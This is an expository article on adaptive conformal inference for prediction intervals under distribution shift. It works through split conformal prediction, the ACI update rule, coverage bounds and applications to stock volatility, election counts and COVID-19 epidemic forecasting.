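# Adaptive conformal inference under distribution shift and its use in epidemic forecasting

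## Prediction intervals and why epidemics break the usual guarantee

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) is a statistical method for putting error margins around forecasts of a quantity measured repeatedly over time, such as weekly hospital admissions for influenza. It takes the forecasts of any existing model and widens or narrows the margins as outcomes come in, so that in the long run a chosen share of outcomes falls inside them. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed it in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* for data whose generating process changes over time in unknown ways, and one of the first tests was on stock-market volatility. Epidemics also change in such ways. ACI modifies conformal prediction, an older technique that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s. Conformal prediction has a proven guarantee for any forecasting model, however bad, but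 the proof relies on an assumption about the data that epidemics do not satisfy.

### An interval from ten past errors

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value with a stated frequency. Someone who forecasts "174 to 226 admissions next week" as an 80% interval expects about four in five such intervals to contain the outcome. Coverage is the share that actually contain it, and an outcome outside its interval is a miss. The target coverage is usually written 1 − α, so α is 0.2 here. It is hard to reach the target with intervals narrow enough to plan by, though a range from zero to the whole population would never miss.

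Suppose a model has been forecasting weekly admissions in a region where the count hovers around 200. It is the base forecaster, and its inner workings make no difference to what follows. Split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe as the most widely used version of the technique, starts by setting aside some past weeks that played no part in fitting the model. (Errors on the weeks used for fitting would be misleadingly small.) For each of these calibration weeks the analyst computes a conformity score, a number that grows as the outcome fits the forecast worse. The absolute error is the simplest choice. Say that ten weeks gave these errors, sorted:

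3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14, 17, 21, 26, 40

The margin is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n is the number of calibration scores and the brackets mean rounding up. For an 80% interval with ten scores, 11 × 0.8 is 8.8, so the margin is the ninth score, 26, rather than the eighth. If the model forecasts 200 for next week, the interval runs from 174 to 226.

With ten past errors, a 90% interval uses the tenth score, 40. A 95% interval would require an eleventh score, which does not exist, so the rule returns an infinite interval. A finite 95% interval requires at least nineteen past errors.

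### Where the guarantee comes from

The proof assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Exchangeable values share one distribution but need not be independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

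Now put next week's score, still unknown, together with the ten old ones, and assume no ties. If the eleven scores are exchangeable, the new one is as likely to be the smallest as the second smallest, and so on up to the largest. Its rank is uniform on 1 to 11. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new score is no larger than the ninth smallest old score, which means when its rank among the eleven is nine or lower. That has probability 9/11, or about 82%. For general n the same counting gives

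1 − α ≤ P(next outcome falls inside its interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The lower bound on coverage holds even when scores are tied, but the upper bound requires that there be no ties. The "n + 1" in the rule also comes from this counting. Without that correction, the margin would be the eighth score and coverage would be 8/11, about 73%.

The argument holds even when the base forecaster is poor, because its large errors produce wide intervals that still have the guaranteed coverage. The argument does require the rank to be uniform, and this is the only step that uses exchangeability.

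Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all the calibration sets and next weeks that might have occurred. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that it can hold even if every miss falls in one group of cases. An 80% interval that fails only during surges would satisfy the guarantee but be close to useless to a hospital planner.

### Starting from quantiles instead of a point

A fixed margin around a single number gives every week an interval of the same width. Epidemic forecasters mostly publish quantiles, which already express how uncertain each particular week is. The τ quantile of a distribution is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability τ, so the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles bound an 80% interval. Models usually learn quantiles by minimising the pinball loss, which for an outcome y and a proposed quantile q equals

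τ(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

At τ = 0.9, an outcome ten units above q gives a loss of 9 and an outcome ten units below gives a loss of 1, so minimizing the loss favors a high q. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − τ per unit for each outcome below q and reduces it by τ per unit for each outcome above. These effects cancel when a share τ of the outcomes lies below q, so the loss is smallest at the τ-quantile.

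Quantiles fitted in this way come with no promise about coverage in a finite sample. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, found that neural networks trained for the purpose can undercover substantially. Their remedy keeps the fitted interval, from l to u, and changes only the conformity score, which becomes the larger of l − y and y − u. The score is positive when the outcome lies outside the interval, by the distance to the nearer end, and negative when it lies inside. The rest of the recipe stays as it was. Suppose ten past 80% intervals gave the scores

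−30, −22, −18, −11, −6, −2, 4, 9, 15, 33.

Four outcomes fell outside the model's "80%" intervals, so the intervals covered 60% of them. The ninth score is 15, so the next interval widens by 15 at each end. An interval of 170 to 240, for example, becomes 155 to 255. If the ninth score had been negative, the interval would have shrunk.

On simulated data with uneven noise and a 90% target, Romano and colleagues got intervals of average length 1.99 from this method and 2.91 from the fixed-margin version, with coverage near 91% for both. They also give a variant that corrects each end of the interval using its own scores, which suits errors that lean to one side, as epidemic forecast errors do.

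### What a wave does to the ranks

Weekly epidemic data are not exchangeable, because their order matters. This week's infections cause next week's, so counts climb for weeks and then fall for weeks. A new variant can spread faster than anything in the calibration data. People change their behaviour in response to the numbers the model is forecasting. The way infections are counted also changes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US states altered their case definitions, laboratories gained or lost capacity, home tests kept some infections out of the official count, and authorities later revised their figures. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (Sun, 2022) lists seasonal and infrastructural shifts in epidemiological data among the standard ways a time series stops being exchangeable.

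Forecast errors also depend on the stage of the epidemic. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, found that forecasting teams generally predicted too few cases while an epidemic was growing and too many while it was shrinking. Errors with the same sign therefore tend to occur in runs rather than in random order.

Suppose the ten quiet-period errors came from the simplest possible base forecaster, which predicts that next week's admissions will equal this week's. Then a wave starts, and admissions grow by 30% a week.

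| Week of the wave | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Margin from the quiet period | Margin recomputed every week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 260 | 60 | 26 | 26 |
| 2 | 260 | 338 | 78 | 26 | 40 |
| 3 | 338 | 439 | 101 | 26 | 60 |
| 4 | 439 | 571 | 132 | 26 | 78 |

The 80% interval misses all four times, always on the same side. Adding each new error to the calibration set, as in the last column, helps too slowly because only one large score enters each week while the ten small ones remain. If all fourteen scores were exchangeable, the chance that the last four would be the four largest would be 1 in 1,001.

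A better conformity score reduces this problem. If each error is divided by the forecast, the relative error is 30% in every week of the wave, compared with at most about 20% in the quiet period, and the weekly recomputed interval becomes wide enough after two misses. But this works only because the toy wave grows at a constant rate. When growth speeds up or turns into decline, the relative errors change too.

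*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) bounds how far coverage can fall below its target. For each of the n calibration weeks, the bound compares the distribution of the original sequence with its distribution after that week and the new week are swapped. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For ordinary split conformal prediction, the loss of coverage is at most the sum of these n distances divided by n + 1. When the calibration weeks are quiet and the new week falls in a wave, the distances are all close to 1 and the bound allows coverage of zero.

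Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper form that compares only the sequences of errors. Under this form, a shift does not reduce the guaranteed coverage if the base forecaster anticipates it and its errors are distributed as before. The same shift can therefore make one model's intervals unreliable but not another's. For example, in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) calibrated 90% prediction sets for eight supply-chain classification tasks on data from February to July 2020 and tested them on later months. Coverage dropped by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another, although standard tests detected a distribution shift on all eight.

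### How forecast hubs collect and score forecasts

Researchers who apply these methods to real forecasts mostly use those from forecast hubs, which collect forecasts from many teams in one format and combine them. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, working with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), began collecting death forecasts in April 2020 and case forecasts that July. Teams forecasting cases predicted the number newly reported each week, Sunday to Saturday, for the nation, each state and territory, and each of 3,143 counties. They could forecast up to eight weeks ahead, a distance called the horizon. For each place and horizon, they submitted seven quantiles, at levels 0.025, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.975, which give a median and three nested intervals of 50%, 80% and 95%. Other targets and later studies use more quantiles. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed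 neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) scores a median and eleven intervals, or 23 quantiles in all.

The hub's main ensemble took the median of all submitted values at each quantile level. For comparison, the hub ran a baseline much like the toy forecaster above. The baseline used last week's count as its median and based its spread on its past errors.

A format of this kind rules out scores that need a full probability distribution, such as the logarithmic score that earlier forecasting contests used. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out the alternative that became, as *EpiFlow* (2026) puts it, the de facto standard in the field. For a single interval from l to u at level 1 − α, the interval score is

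(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval),

and lower is better. The first term charges for width and the second for misses, with a steeper penalty when the interval claimed more confidence. Take the interval from 174 to 226 and the outcome 260 from the first week of the wave. The width is 52, the outcome lies 34 above the top, and 2/α is 10, so the score is 52 + 340 = 392. An interval from 140 to 260 would have scored 120. In a quiet week with 210 admissions, though, the narrow interval scores 52 and the wide one still 120.

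The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × (interval score at level 1 − αₖ)] / (K + ½).

Each interval's weighted score equals the sum of the pinball losses of its lower and upper ends, and ½|y − m| is the pinball loss of the median. So the WIS is twice the average pinball loss over all the submitted quantiles. The WIS is a proper score, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the quantiles they believe in.

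Forecasts evaluated with the weighted interval score (WIS) still need a separate check on coverage, because a forecast can score better than others through an accurate median even if its intervals are much too narrow. WIS is in the units of the data, so large places and large waves dominate any average unless the evaluator rescales the scores.

### The record of unadjusted forecasts

Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts that teams sent to the US hub between July 2020 and December 2021, at horizons of one to four weeks. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic scale. Some teams' 95% intervals covered as few as 23% of outcomes, and only one team reached 90% coverage at all scales. At the state level, seven of 22 teams had a better weighted interval score (WIS) than the baseline.

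As in the toy example, the misses clustered in periods of growth. Coverage of the 95% intervals was highest in the troughs between waves and fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals for states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes. After repeated episodes like this, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the reported count was outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

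Reporting problems do not seem to explain much of this. When Lopez and colleagues dropped the weeks with revised counts, and then the weeks with outlying counts, their regression results on forecast skill barely changed. Only three of the 26 models evaluated let social distancing or other behaviour change within the forecast period.

The one team with near-nominal coverage, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models with weights that its members set by hand each week after looking at the previous week's performance. This resembles online adjustment, but the evidence that it produced the near-nominal coverage is thin. Lopez and colleagues could not separate the effect of the hand weighting from that of the models and data, and LNQ-ens1 stopped submitting in June 2021, before Delta and Omicron.

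Case counts were also unusually hard to forecast. Reported cases change before hospital admissions and deaths do, so death forecasters could use them as an early signal, while case forecasters had nothing comparable. The hub's ensemble had better coverage for deaths than for cases.

Average coverage has improved greatly since 2021, though on an easier task. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, report on the hospital-admission forecasts that the UK Health Security Agency issued for COVID-19 and influenza. The 90% intervals covered close to 90% of outcomes for both diseases at every geographic level, and the 50% intervals often covered more than 50%. But the horizon was only 14 days, COVID-19 admissions stayed nearly flat all winter, and the agency paused its forecasts over Christmas, just when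 influenza peaked. Coverage also dropped in mid-November, when influenza admissions rose earlier than expected, so the start of a wave was still a weak spot.

### Other repairs

One response to shift is to weight each old score by the ratio of its input's probability now to its probability then. This assumes that the ratio is known and that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, though a new variant can change it. Another response is to give old scores less weight, using the decaying weights that Barber and colleagues analyse, or to drop them, using a sliding window. Both versions assume that recent weeks resemble the next one. EnbPI, a sliding-window method that Sun reviews, has a coverage proof that requires the errors to be stationary and the dependence between them to vanish as they get further apart in time. ACI adjusts the interval after each outcome, according to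 whether the interval contained it, and needs none of these assumptions.

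## How adaptive conformal inference adjusts an interval after each outcome

For a 90% interval, split conformal prediction always sets its margin at about the 90th percentile of past errors. After a shift, that percentile no longer gives 90% coverage, but a different percentile of the same errors may. For example, if errors have grown a little, a margin larger than 97% of the old errors might be larger than only 90% of the new ones. ACI searches for the right percentile by trial and error. It replaces the fixed α of split conformal prediction with a working level α_t, which it adjusts after every outcome.

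### The update rule

The rule of Gibbs and Candès is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and the step size γ is a small positive number. A forecaster who uses it starts with α_1 = α and repeats four steps:

1. Get the next forecast from the base forecaster.
2. Find the smallest past score that is at least as large as a share 1 − α_t of all past scores, and use it as the margin.
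3. When the outcome arrives, record a hit or a miss and add the new score to the list.
4. After a hit, raise the level by γα. After a miss, lower it by γ(1 − α).

The working level is a miss rate, so a lower level means a wider interval. With α = 0.1, one miss lowers the level by as much as nine hits raise it, so the level can stay in the same region over a long stretch only if about one outcome in ten is a miss. The long-run guarantee comes from this balance. Step 2 leaves out the "+ 1" that makes an argument about ranks exact in split conformal prediction, since ACI does not rely on that argument.

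The update uses only whether the interval contained the outcome, so the base forecaster, the score and the list of past scores can all change from week to week. Gibbs and Candès advise refitting the model at every step, since a better model gives shorter intervals. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) extends the update to any family of nested intervals. When errors lean to one side, an analyst can run the rule separately for each end of the interval, with a target of α/2 for each. Wang and Girolimetto (2026) do this in *conformalForecast*, a software package for time series.

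Because a single hit or miss is a crude signal, Gibbs and Candès tried replacing err_t with a weighted average of its values so far, with each step back in time weighted 5% less. The working level followed almost the same path, but more smoothly, so they kept the simpler rule.

Step 3 alone is the weekly recalculation that reacted too slowly in the toy wave. In *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of adding step 4. They simulated 1,000 forecast errors, each equal to 0.99 times the previous one plus a little noise, so that errors of the same sign came in long runs. They used the first 500 for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage on the rest. Step 3 alone, which updates the calibration scores but keeps the level fixed, covered 72.6%, with many misses in a row. ACI covered 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05. This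 is a single simulated series, but the errors of epidemic forecasts also come in such runs.

### The ideal level and why it moves

Let M_t(β) be the probability of a miss at time t if the working level were β. Raising β narrows the interval, so M_t(β) rises from 0 at β = 0 to 1 at β = 1. Gibbs and Candès define the ideal level α*_t as the largest β between 0 and 1 for which M_t(β) is at most α. If the quantiles of the past scores change smoothly with the level, and the new score has zero probability of equaling the margin, the miss probability at α*_t is exactly α.

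Suppose a model forecasts weekly deaths and its past errors are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The target is 90% coverage. The ideal level for next week depends on how large next week's error may be:

| Next week's error is spread evenly over | Margin that gives 90% coverage | Ideal level α*_t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 100 | 90 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 110 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 0 to 50 | 45 | 0.55 |
| 0 to 150 | 135 | 0 |

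Without a shift, the ideal level equals α. If errors grow by 10%, it falls to 0.01, because the margin must exceed nearly all past errors. In the last row, no past error is large enough to serve as the margin. Even a margin of 100 would miss a third of the time, so the definition gives a level of 0, which makes the interval infinite. Until larger errors enter the list, ACI can reach 90% coverage only by mixing infinite intervals with ones that are too narrow. This can happen at the start of an epidemic wave.

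The ideal level, α*_t, also depends on which past scores are in the list. Gibbs and Candès (2022) point out in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* that a list fixed in advance becomes outdated, so α*_t varies widely and is harder to track. They often use only the most recent scores.

Forecasters cannot observe α*_t, because each week yields only a hit or a miss, but on average the update moves the working level toward it. In the second row of the table, a working level of 0.1 gives a margin of 90 and a miss probability of 20/110, or 18%. Because this is above 10%, the expected change in the level is negative. Below 0.01, the miss probability is under 10% and the expected change is positive. Most individual steps from a level of 0.1 would still go the wrong way, because 82% of outcomes would be hits and each hit would raise the level.

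Bastani and colleagues first raised the objection that the working level might swing from far below α*_t to far above it, so that too many hits at one time cancel too many misses at another. The average coverage would still look right, although the rule had never found the right level. Gibbs and Candès accept this as a natural objection in the 2022 paper.

### Three misses in a row

In this example, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, so a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005. The base forecaster predicts weekly deaths in a state and has 100 past absolute errors. The 90th smallest is 40 deaths, the 95th is 55, the 99th is 85 and the largest is 100. This list stays fixed to show the effect of the level alone.

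The first interval has a margin of 40 and misses the outcome. The level drops to 0.055 and the margin grows to 55. A second miss lowers the level to 0.01 and widens the margin to 85. A third lowers the level to −0.035. Step 2 now requires a score at least as large as 103.5% of past scores. No such score exists, so the interval is infinite by convention.

An infinite interval cannot miss, so the level now rises by 0.005 a week. It takes seven weeks to get back to 0, and during those weeks the interval includes every possible number of deaths. If the next twenty intervals are also hits, the level returns to 0.1. The thirty weeks then include three misses and 27 hits, so coverage is exactly 90%, but nearly a quarter of the intervals give no information.

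Infinite intervals can occur sooner when the record is short. An analyst who keeps the "+ 1" correction gets an infinite interval whenever α_t is below 1/(n + 1). With fifty past weeks, that threshold is just under 0.02, so two misses are enough to produce one.

The coverage guarantee depends on letting the level fall below 0, as Wang and Girolimetto and *When World Models Lie* (2026) both state. The distance below 0 records misses that later hits have to offset. Suppose that every finite interval misses during a bad stretch, and that a level of 0 gives an infinite interval. A rule that stopped the level at 0 would issue an infinite interval, raise the level to 0.005 after the hit, miss with the next interval and return to 0. Repeating this cycle would give 50% coverage.

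Levels above 1 cause the opposite problem, an empty interval that is certain to miss. Such levels are rarer, since it would take 180 hits in a row to raise the level from 0.1 to 1. Zaffran and colleagues found that infinite intervals can be frequent for some step sizes. To avoid empty intervals, they shrink the interval to the point forecast when the level reaches 1.

Infinite intervals also make the average width meaningless. Zaffran and colleagues either report the median width or replace each infinite width with twice the largest error in the data. Two studies can therefore give different average widths for the same ACI intervals.

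### The rule as gradient descent

The update is a standard optimization method applied to the pinball loss. For each outcome, let β_t be the highest working level at which the interval would still have contained it. If the error is 60 deaths and 95 of the 100 past errors are smaller, β_t is 0.05. Aside from ties, the interval misses exactly when the working level α_t is greater than β_t.

The ACI rule is online gradient descent on the pinball loss, with β_t as the outcome and α_t as a proposed α-quantile for it. As a function of α_t, the loss has slope −α after a hit and 1 − α after a miss. Gradient descent subtracts the step size γ times this slope from α_t, so the level rises by γα after a hit and falls by γ(1 − α) after a miss. The method is "online" because it takes one step for each new outcome and does not go back over old ones.

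ACI estimates the α-quantile of the β_t. When scores are exchangeable, their ranks are uniform, so β_t is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 and its α-quantile is close to α. When errors grow, the values of β_t cluster near 0 and the quantile falls. If the conditions for exact coverage hold, this quantile is the ideal level α*_t, because M_t(β) is the probability that β_t lies below β.

A weakness of this update is that a larger miss does not produce a larger correction, because the gradient of the pinball loss is the same however far the outcome lies from the quantile. Missing a sudden surge by a thousand deaths moves the level only as much as missing by one.

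Gibbs and Candès mention the connection to online gradient descent only in passing. The usual theory of online gradient descent compares a method with the best fixed choice in hindsight, whereas they wanted to track a level that changes over time.

### Moving the threshold itself

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, apply the same descent directly to the scores. They call the result quantile tracking. Let q_t be the threshold on the score at time t, which for absolute errors is the margin. The pinball loss at level 1 − α now compares q_t with the new score, and the gradient step is

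q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

The update has the opposite sign to ACI's because a higher threshold widens the interval. The tracker uses only the current threshold and whether the last interval contained the outcome, so it doesn't need a list of past scores.

Suppose that, in the state with 100 past errors, the tracker starts at 40 deaths and η is 10 deaths. A miss then adds 9 deaths to the margin and a hit removes 1. The errors in the first three weeks are 60, 90 and 130, and then they fall to 50.

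| Week | Error | ACI working level | ACI margin | Tracker margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 0.1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 90 | 0.055 | 55 | 49 |
| 3 | 130 | 0.01 | 85 | 58 |
| 4 | 50 | −0.035 | infinite | 67 |
| 10 | 50 | −0.005 | infinite | 61 |
| 11 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

Both methods produce intervals that miss the outcome three times and then contain it. The tracker's intervals stay finite, so they are usable every week. But its margin grows by only 9 deaths a week, which is too slow when errors grow by 40 a week. If the wave had continued and the error in week 4 had been 170, the tracker's margin of 67 would have been too small, while ACI's infinite interval would have contained the outcome.

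A larger η would help, but the right size depends on the data. With a step size of 10, one miss in a small state raises a margin of 3 deaths to 12. In a large state with a margin of 400, it would take 45 misses in a row to double the margin. Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, identify this dependence on scale as the drawback of avoiding ACI's infinite sets. They add that it is a bigger problem when an analyst has many series or several forecast horizons, and epidemic forecasters have both. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest score in a recent window, which would give 10 deaths here. Wang and Girolimetto's software multiplies the user's step size by the range of past errors.

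Angelopoulos and colleagues show that ACI is itself a quantile tracker, but it avoids the problem by tracking each error's rank among past errors rather than the error itself. The rank is expressed as a share between 0 and 1, and ACI's threshold is 1 − α_t. Because ranks have no units, the same γ can work for a small state and a large one. But ranks cannot exceed 1, so a threshold above 1 does not correspond to any finite margin. The guarantee for tracking errors directly requires them to stay within some bound, known or not, while ACI's guarantee has no such condition.

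Angelopoulos and colleagues say that direct tracking produces neither infinite nor empty sets, but a set can be empty when the score is the absolute error. If the margin is half a death and the interval contains the outcome, the next threshold is −0.5. The next interval is then empty, because no absolute error is negative, and its certain miss raises the threshold again. With the quantile-based score of Romano and colleagues, a slightly negative threshold is usually harmless and only narrows the model's own interval.

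In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) use "ACI" for the score-threshold version, though they note that the original rule updates the level. They also note that with a constant step size the threshold never converges, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. In the example above, it moves by at least one death every week.

### Stock volatility

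Gibbs and Candès first tested ACI on daily stock prices, predicting the square of each day's return, a measure of volatility. Their base forecaster was a GARCH(1,1) model, common in economics, which predicts the next day's variance from the latest squared return and the previous variance estimate. They refitted it every day on the last 1,250 trading days, about five years. The conformity score was the absolute error divided by the forecast, and the margin came from the last 1,250 scores. The target coverage was 90% and γ was 0.005.

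The comparison method used the same forecasts and moving window of scores but kept the level at 0.1. Gibbs and Candès computed coverage over moving windows of 500 days, since a method can have good average coverage and still fail for years at a time. They also simulated independent misses with probability 0.1 to see how much coverage would vary by chance. The standard deviation of this variation over 500 days is about 1.3 percentage points.

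They examined twelve stocks and indices and focused on four for which the fixed level clearly failed: Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae. The fixed-level method's coverage of these four drifted far from 90% for long periods, and it failed to cover Fannie Mae's volatility during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage stayed within the range of the simulated misses. ACI also did well on the other eight series, so focusing on these four exaggerates how often a fixed level fails but not how well ACI works.

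The evidence covers coverage but not how wide the intervals had to be. Gibbs and Candès also chose γ = 0.005 after seeing how it performed on the data. It kept the level fairly stable while still adapting to the shifts they saw, although larger values protected against the shifts too. At this γ, each miss lowers the level by only 0.0045, so it would take 23 misses in a row to go from 0.1 to below 0. That is about a month of trading on daily data, but on weekly data it is longer than many epidemic waves, so this choice of γ does not carry over to weekly epidemic forecasts.

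### Why a normalized score worked better

Gibbs and Candès repeated the volatility test with the raw absolute error as the score. Coverage on the same four stocks swung much further from 90%, although the forecasts, the update rule and the step size were the same.

In a calm period, a model might predict a squared return of 0.0001, a daily move of 1%, and in a turbulent period 0.0016, a move of 4%. If outcomes typically differ from the forecast by half its value, the raw error is 0.00005 in the calm period and 0.0008 in the turbulent one. When turbulence begins, nearly all past raw errors are too small, and the ideal level falls toward 0. When calm returns, the past errors include many large ones, and the ideal level rises far above 0.1. The working level has to follow these changes in steps of 0.0045 or 0.0005. The normalized error is about 0.5 in both periods, so with it the ideal level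 hardly moves.

The choice of score determines how much the update has to adjust the level. Gibbs and Candès found that a larger γ partly made up for using the raw score but made the level less stable. For epidemic counts, the corresponding score is the relative error, which helped in the toy wave as long as growth was steady.

### Election night 2020

The second experiment used county vote counts from the 2020 US presidential election. On election night, *The Washington Post* predicted county totals with conformalized quantile regression, calibrated on the counties that had already reported. The data would have been exchangeable if counties had reported in random order, but eastern counties tend to report before western ones, and small rural counties before large urban ones.

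Gibbs and Candès reproduced the core of this method to predict Joe Biden's votes in the 3,111 counties for which they had matching data. For each county, they predicted the relative change from the 2016 Democratic vote using its population's ethnic composition, age, sex, income and education. After the first 500 counties, they issued 90% intervals one county at a time. At each step, they randomly split the counties counted so far, fitted a linear quantile regression on three quarters of them and computed conformity scores on the remaining quarter.

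With a fixed level, coverage over windows of 300 counties dropped sharply when the count moved into a new time zone. ACI kept coverage near 90%, with deviations about as large as would occur if misses were random and independent.

Gibbs and Candès used real votes but put the counties in an artificial order, sorted by time zone from east to west and shuffled within each zone. The test therefore had a few abrupt shifts between zones, exchangeable data within each zone, and none of the drift from rural to urban counties. ACI also received each result before making the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès list delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem, which forecasters who predict deaths four weeks ahead face every week.

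## What long-run coverage promises and what it leaves out

ACI's average coverage was close to 90% on both the stock data and the election data. Gibbs and Candès prove that it approaches the target on any data, regardless of how the data arise or how good the base forecaster is. But the guarantee is for average coverage over a long period, and weekly epidemic records are short.

### The guarantee and its proof

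Suppose ACI starts from a level α_1 between 0 and 1, and that levels below 0 and above 1 again give infinite and empty intervals. Then after any number T of forecasts,

|(number of misses)/T − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(Tγ).

The right-hand side shrinks to 0 as T grows, so long-run coverage approaches 1 − α. The inequality holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, not just with high probability, even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the interval.

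The proof first shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The level falls only after a miss, and a miss cannot happen while the level is below 0, because the interval is then infinite. Every fall therefore starts from 0 or higher, and each is γ(1 − α), which is less than γ, so the level never drops below −γ. Similarly, the level rises only after a hit, and a hit cannot happen while the level is above 1, because the interval is then empty. Each rise is also less than γ, so the level never exceeds 1 + γ.

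It remains to add up the T updates. Each one is α_{t+1} − α_t = γ(α − err_t), and in the sum all the intermediate levels cancel:

α_{T+1} − α_1 = γ(αT − number of misses).

Dividing by −γT gives

(number of misses)/T − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the absolute value of the numerator is at most max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ, which completes the proof.

The last equation is exact, so a forecaster can calculate the coverage error to date from the current level alone. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) makes the same point for a related method. In the earlier example with three misses in a row, the level was back at 0.1 after thirty weeks, so coverage over those weeks was exactly 90%.

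Gibbs and Candès argue that even when the data shift only mildly, the bound cannot be improved much in the early stages, because α_1 may be far from the ideal level. If ACI starts at 0.1 and the ideal level is 0.55, then with γ = 0.05 it needs nine fewer misses than the target rate implies to get there, and with γ = 0.005 it needs ninety fewer.

The proof for the quantile tracker is nearly the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that all scores lie between −b and b and that the threshold starts at 0. Above b, the threshold always covers the score and is then lowered. Below −b, it always misses and is then raised, so it stays within b + η of 0. The average miss rate therefore differs from α by at most (b + η)/(ηT), and judging the strength of this guarantee requires knowing b. With errors of up to 100 deaths and η = 10, the bound is 11/T, or 0.11 after two years of weekly forecasts. If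 a wave can produce errors of 1,000 deaths, the bound is 101/T, or 0.97 after two years, which is too large to be useful.

### The bound in weekly numbers

With α = α_1 = 0.1 and the stock experiment's step size of γ = 0.005, ACI's bound on the gap between the miss rate and its target is 181/T after T forecasts. This gap can never exceed 0.9, so the bound is uninformative for the first 201 forecasts, nearly four years of weekly data. With γ = 0.05, the bound is 19/T, or 0.18 after two years.

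These figures apply equally to too many misses and too few. Too many is usually the greater worry, and the same proof gives a much tighter limit on the excess. The level cannot fall below −γ(1 − α), so the number of misses exceeds αT by at most α_1/γ + 1 − α. This limit is 20.9 misses for γ = 0.005 and 2.9 for γ = 0.05, however long the record.

| Weekly forecasts | Bound, γ = 0.005 | Lowest possible coverage, γ = 0.005 | Bound, γ = 0.05 | Lowest possible coverage, γ = 0.05 |
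| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 52 (one year) | 3.48 | 50% | 0.37 | 84% |
| 104 (two years) | 1.74 | 70% | 0.18 | 87% |
| 260 (five years) | 0.70 | 82% | 0.07 | 89% |
| 520 (ten years) | 0.35 | 86% | 0.04 | 89% |

The coverage guarantee does not account for interval width. The larger step size gives a smaller bound in every row, and a still larger one would reduce it further. With γ = 1, the bound is only 1.9/T, but a single miss at a level of 0.1 would lower the level to −0.8 and make the next eight intervals infinite.

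### What an average can hide

A forecaster could reach 90% coverage without looking at any data by issuing an infinite interval for nine forecasts in every ten and an empty interval for the tenth. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calls this "cheating". Over T forecasts, the strategy's average coverage is within about 1/T of the target, which is at least as good as ACI's guarantee.

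Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, explain the problem by distinguishing the gap between average coverage and the target from the average size of the gaps at each step. The cheating forecaster's coverage probability is 100% in nine weeks, 10 points above the 90% target, and 0% in the tenth, 90 points below it. Its average coverage is therefore 90%, but its average weekly gap is 18 points.

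The misses can also fall in the weeks that matter most. Suppose ACI runs with γ = 0.05 through 88 quiet weeks without a miss, which could happen if most of its past errors date from an earlier wave. The level climbs from 0.1 to 0.54, so the margin shrinks to about the 46th percentile of past errors. Then a wave arrives, and twelve misses in a row bring the level down to 0. Coverage over the hundred weeks is 88%, close to the 90% target, but coverage during the wave is zero. The earlier hits made this worse because each one narrowed the interval before the wave.

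The exact equation from the proof holds for any stretch of weeks if α_1 is the level at the start of that stretch. With γ = 0.05, a ten-week wave can contain at most three misses if the level starts at 0.1 and at most seven if it starts at 0.3. With γ = 0.005, all ten weeks can be misses from either starting level. Wang and Girolimetto warn that long-run calibration does not imply coverage in every local window or coverage of a whole forecast path at once.

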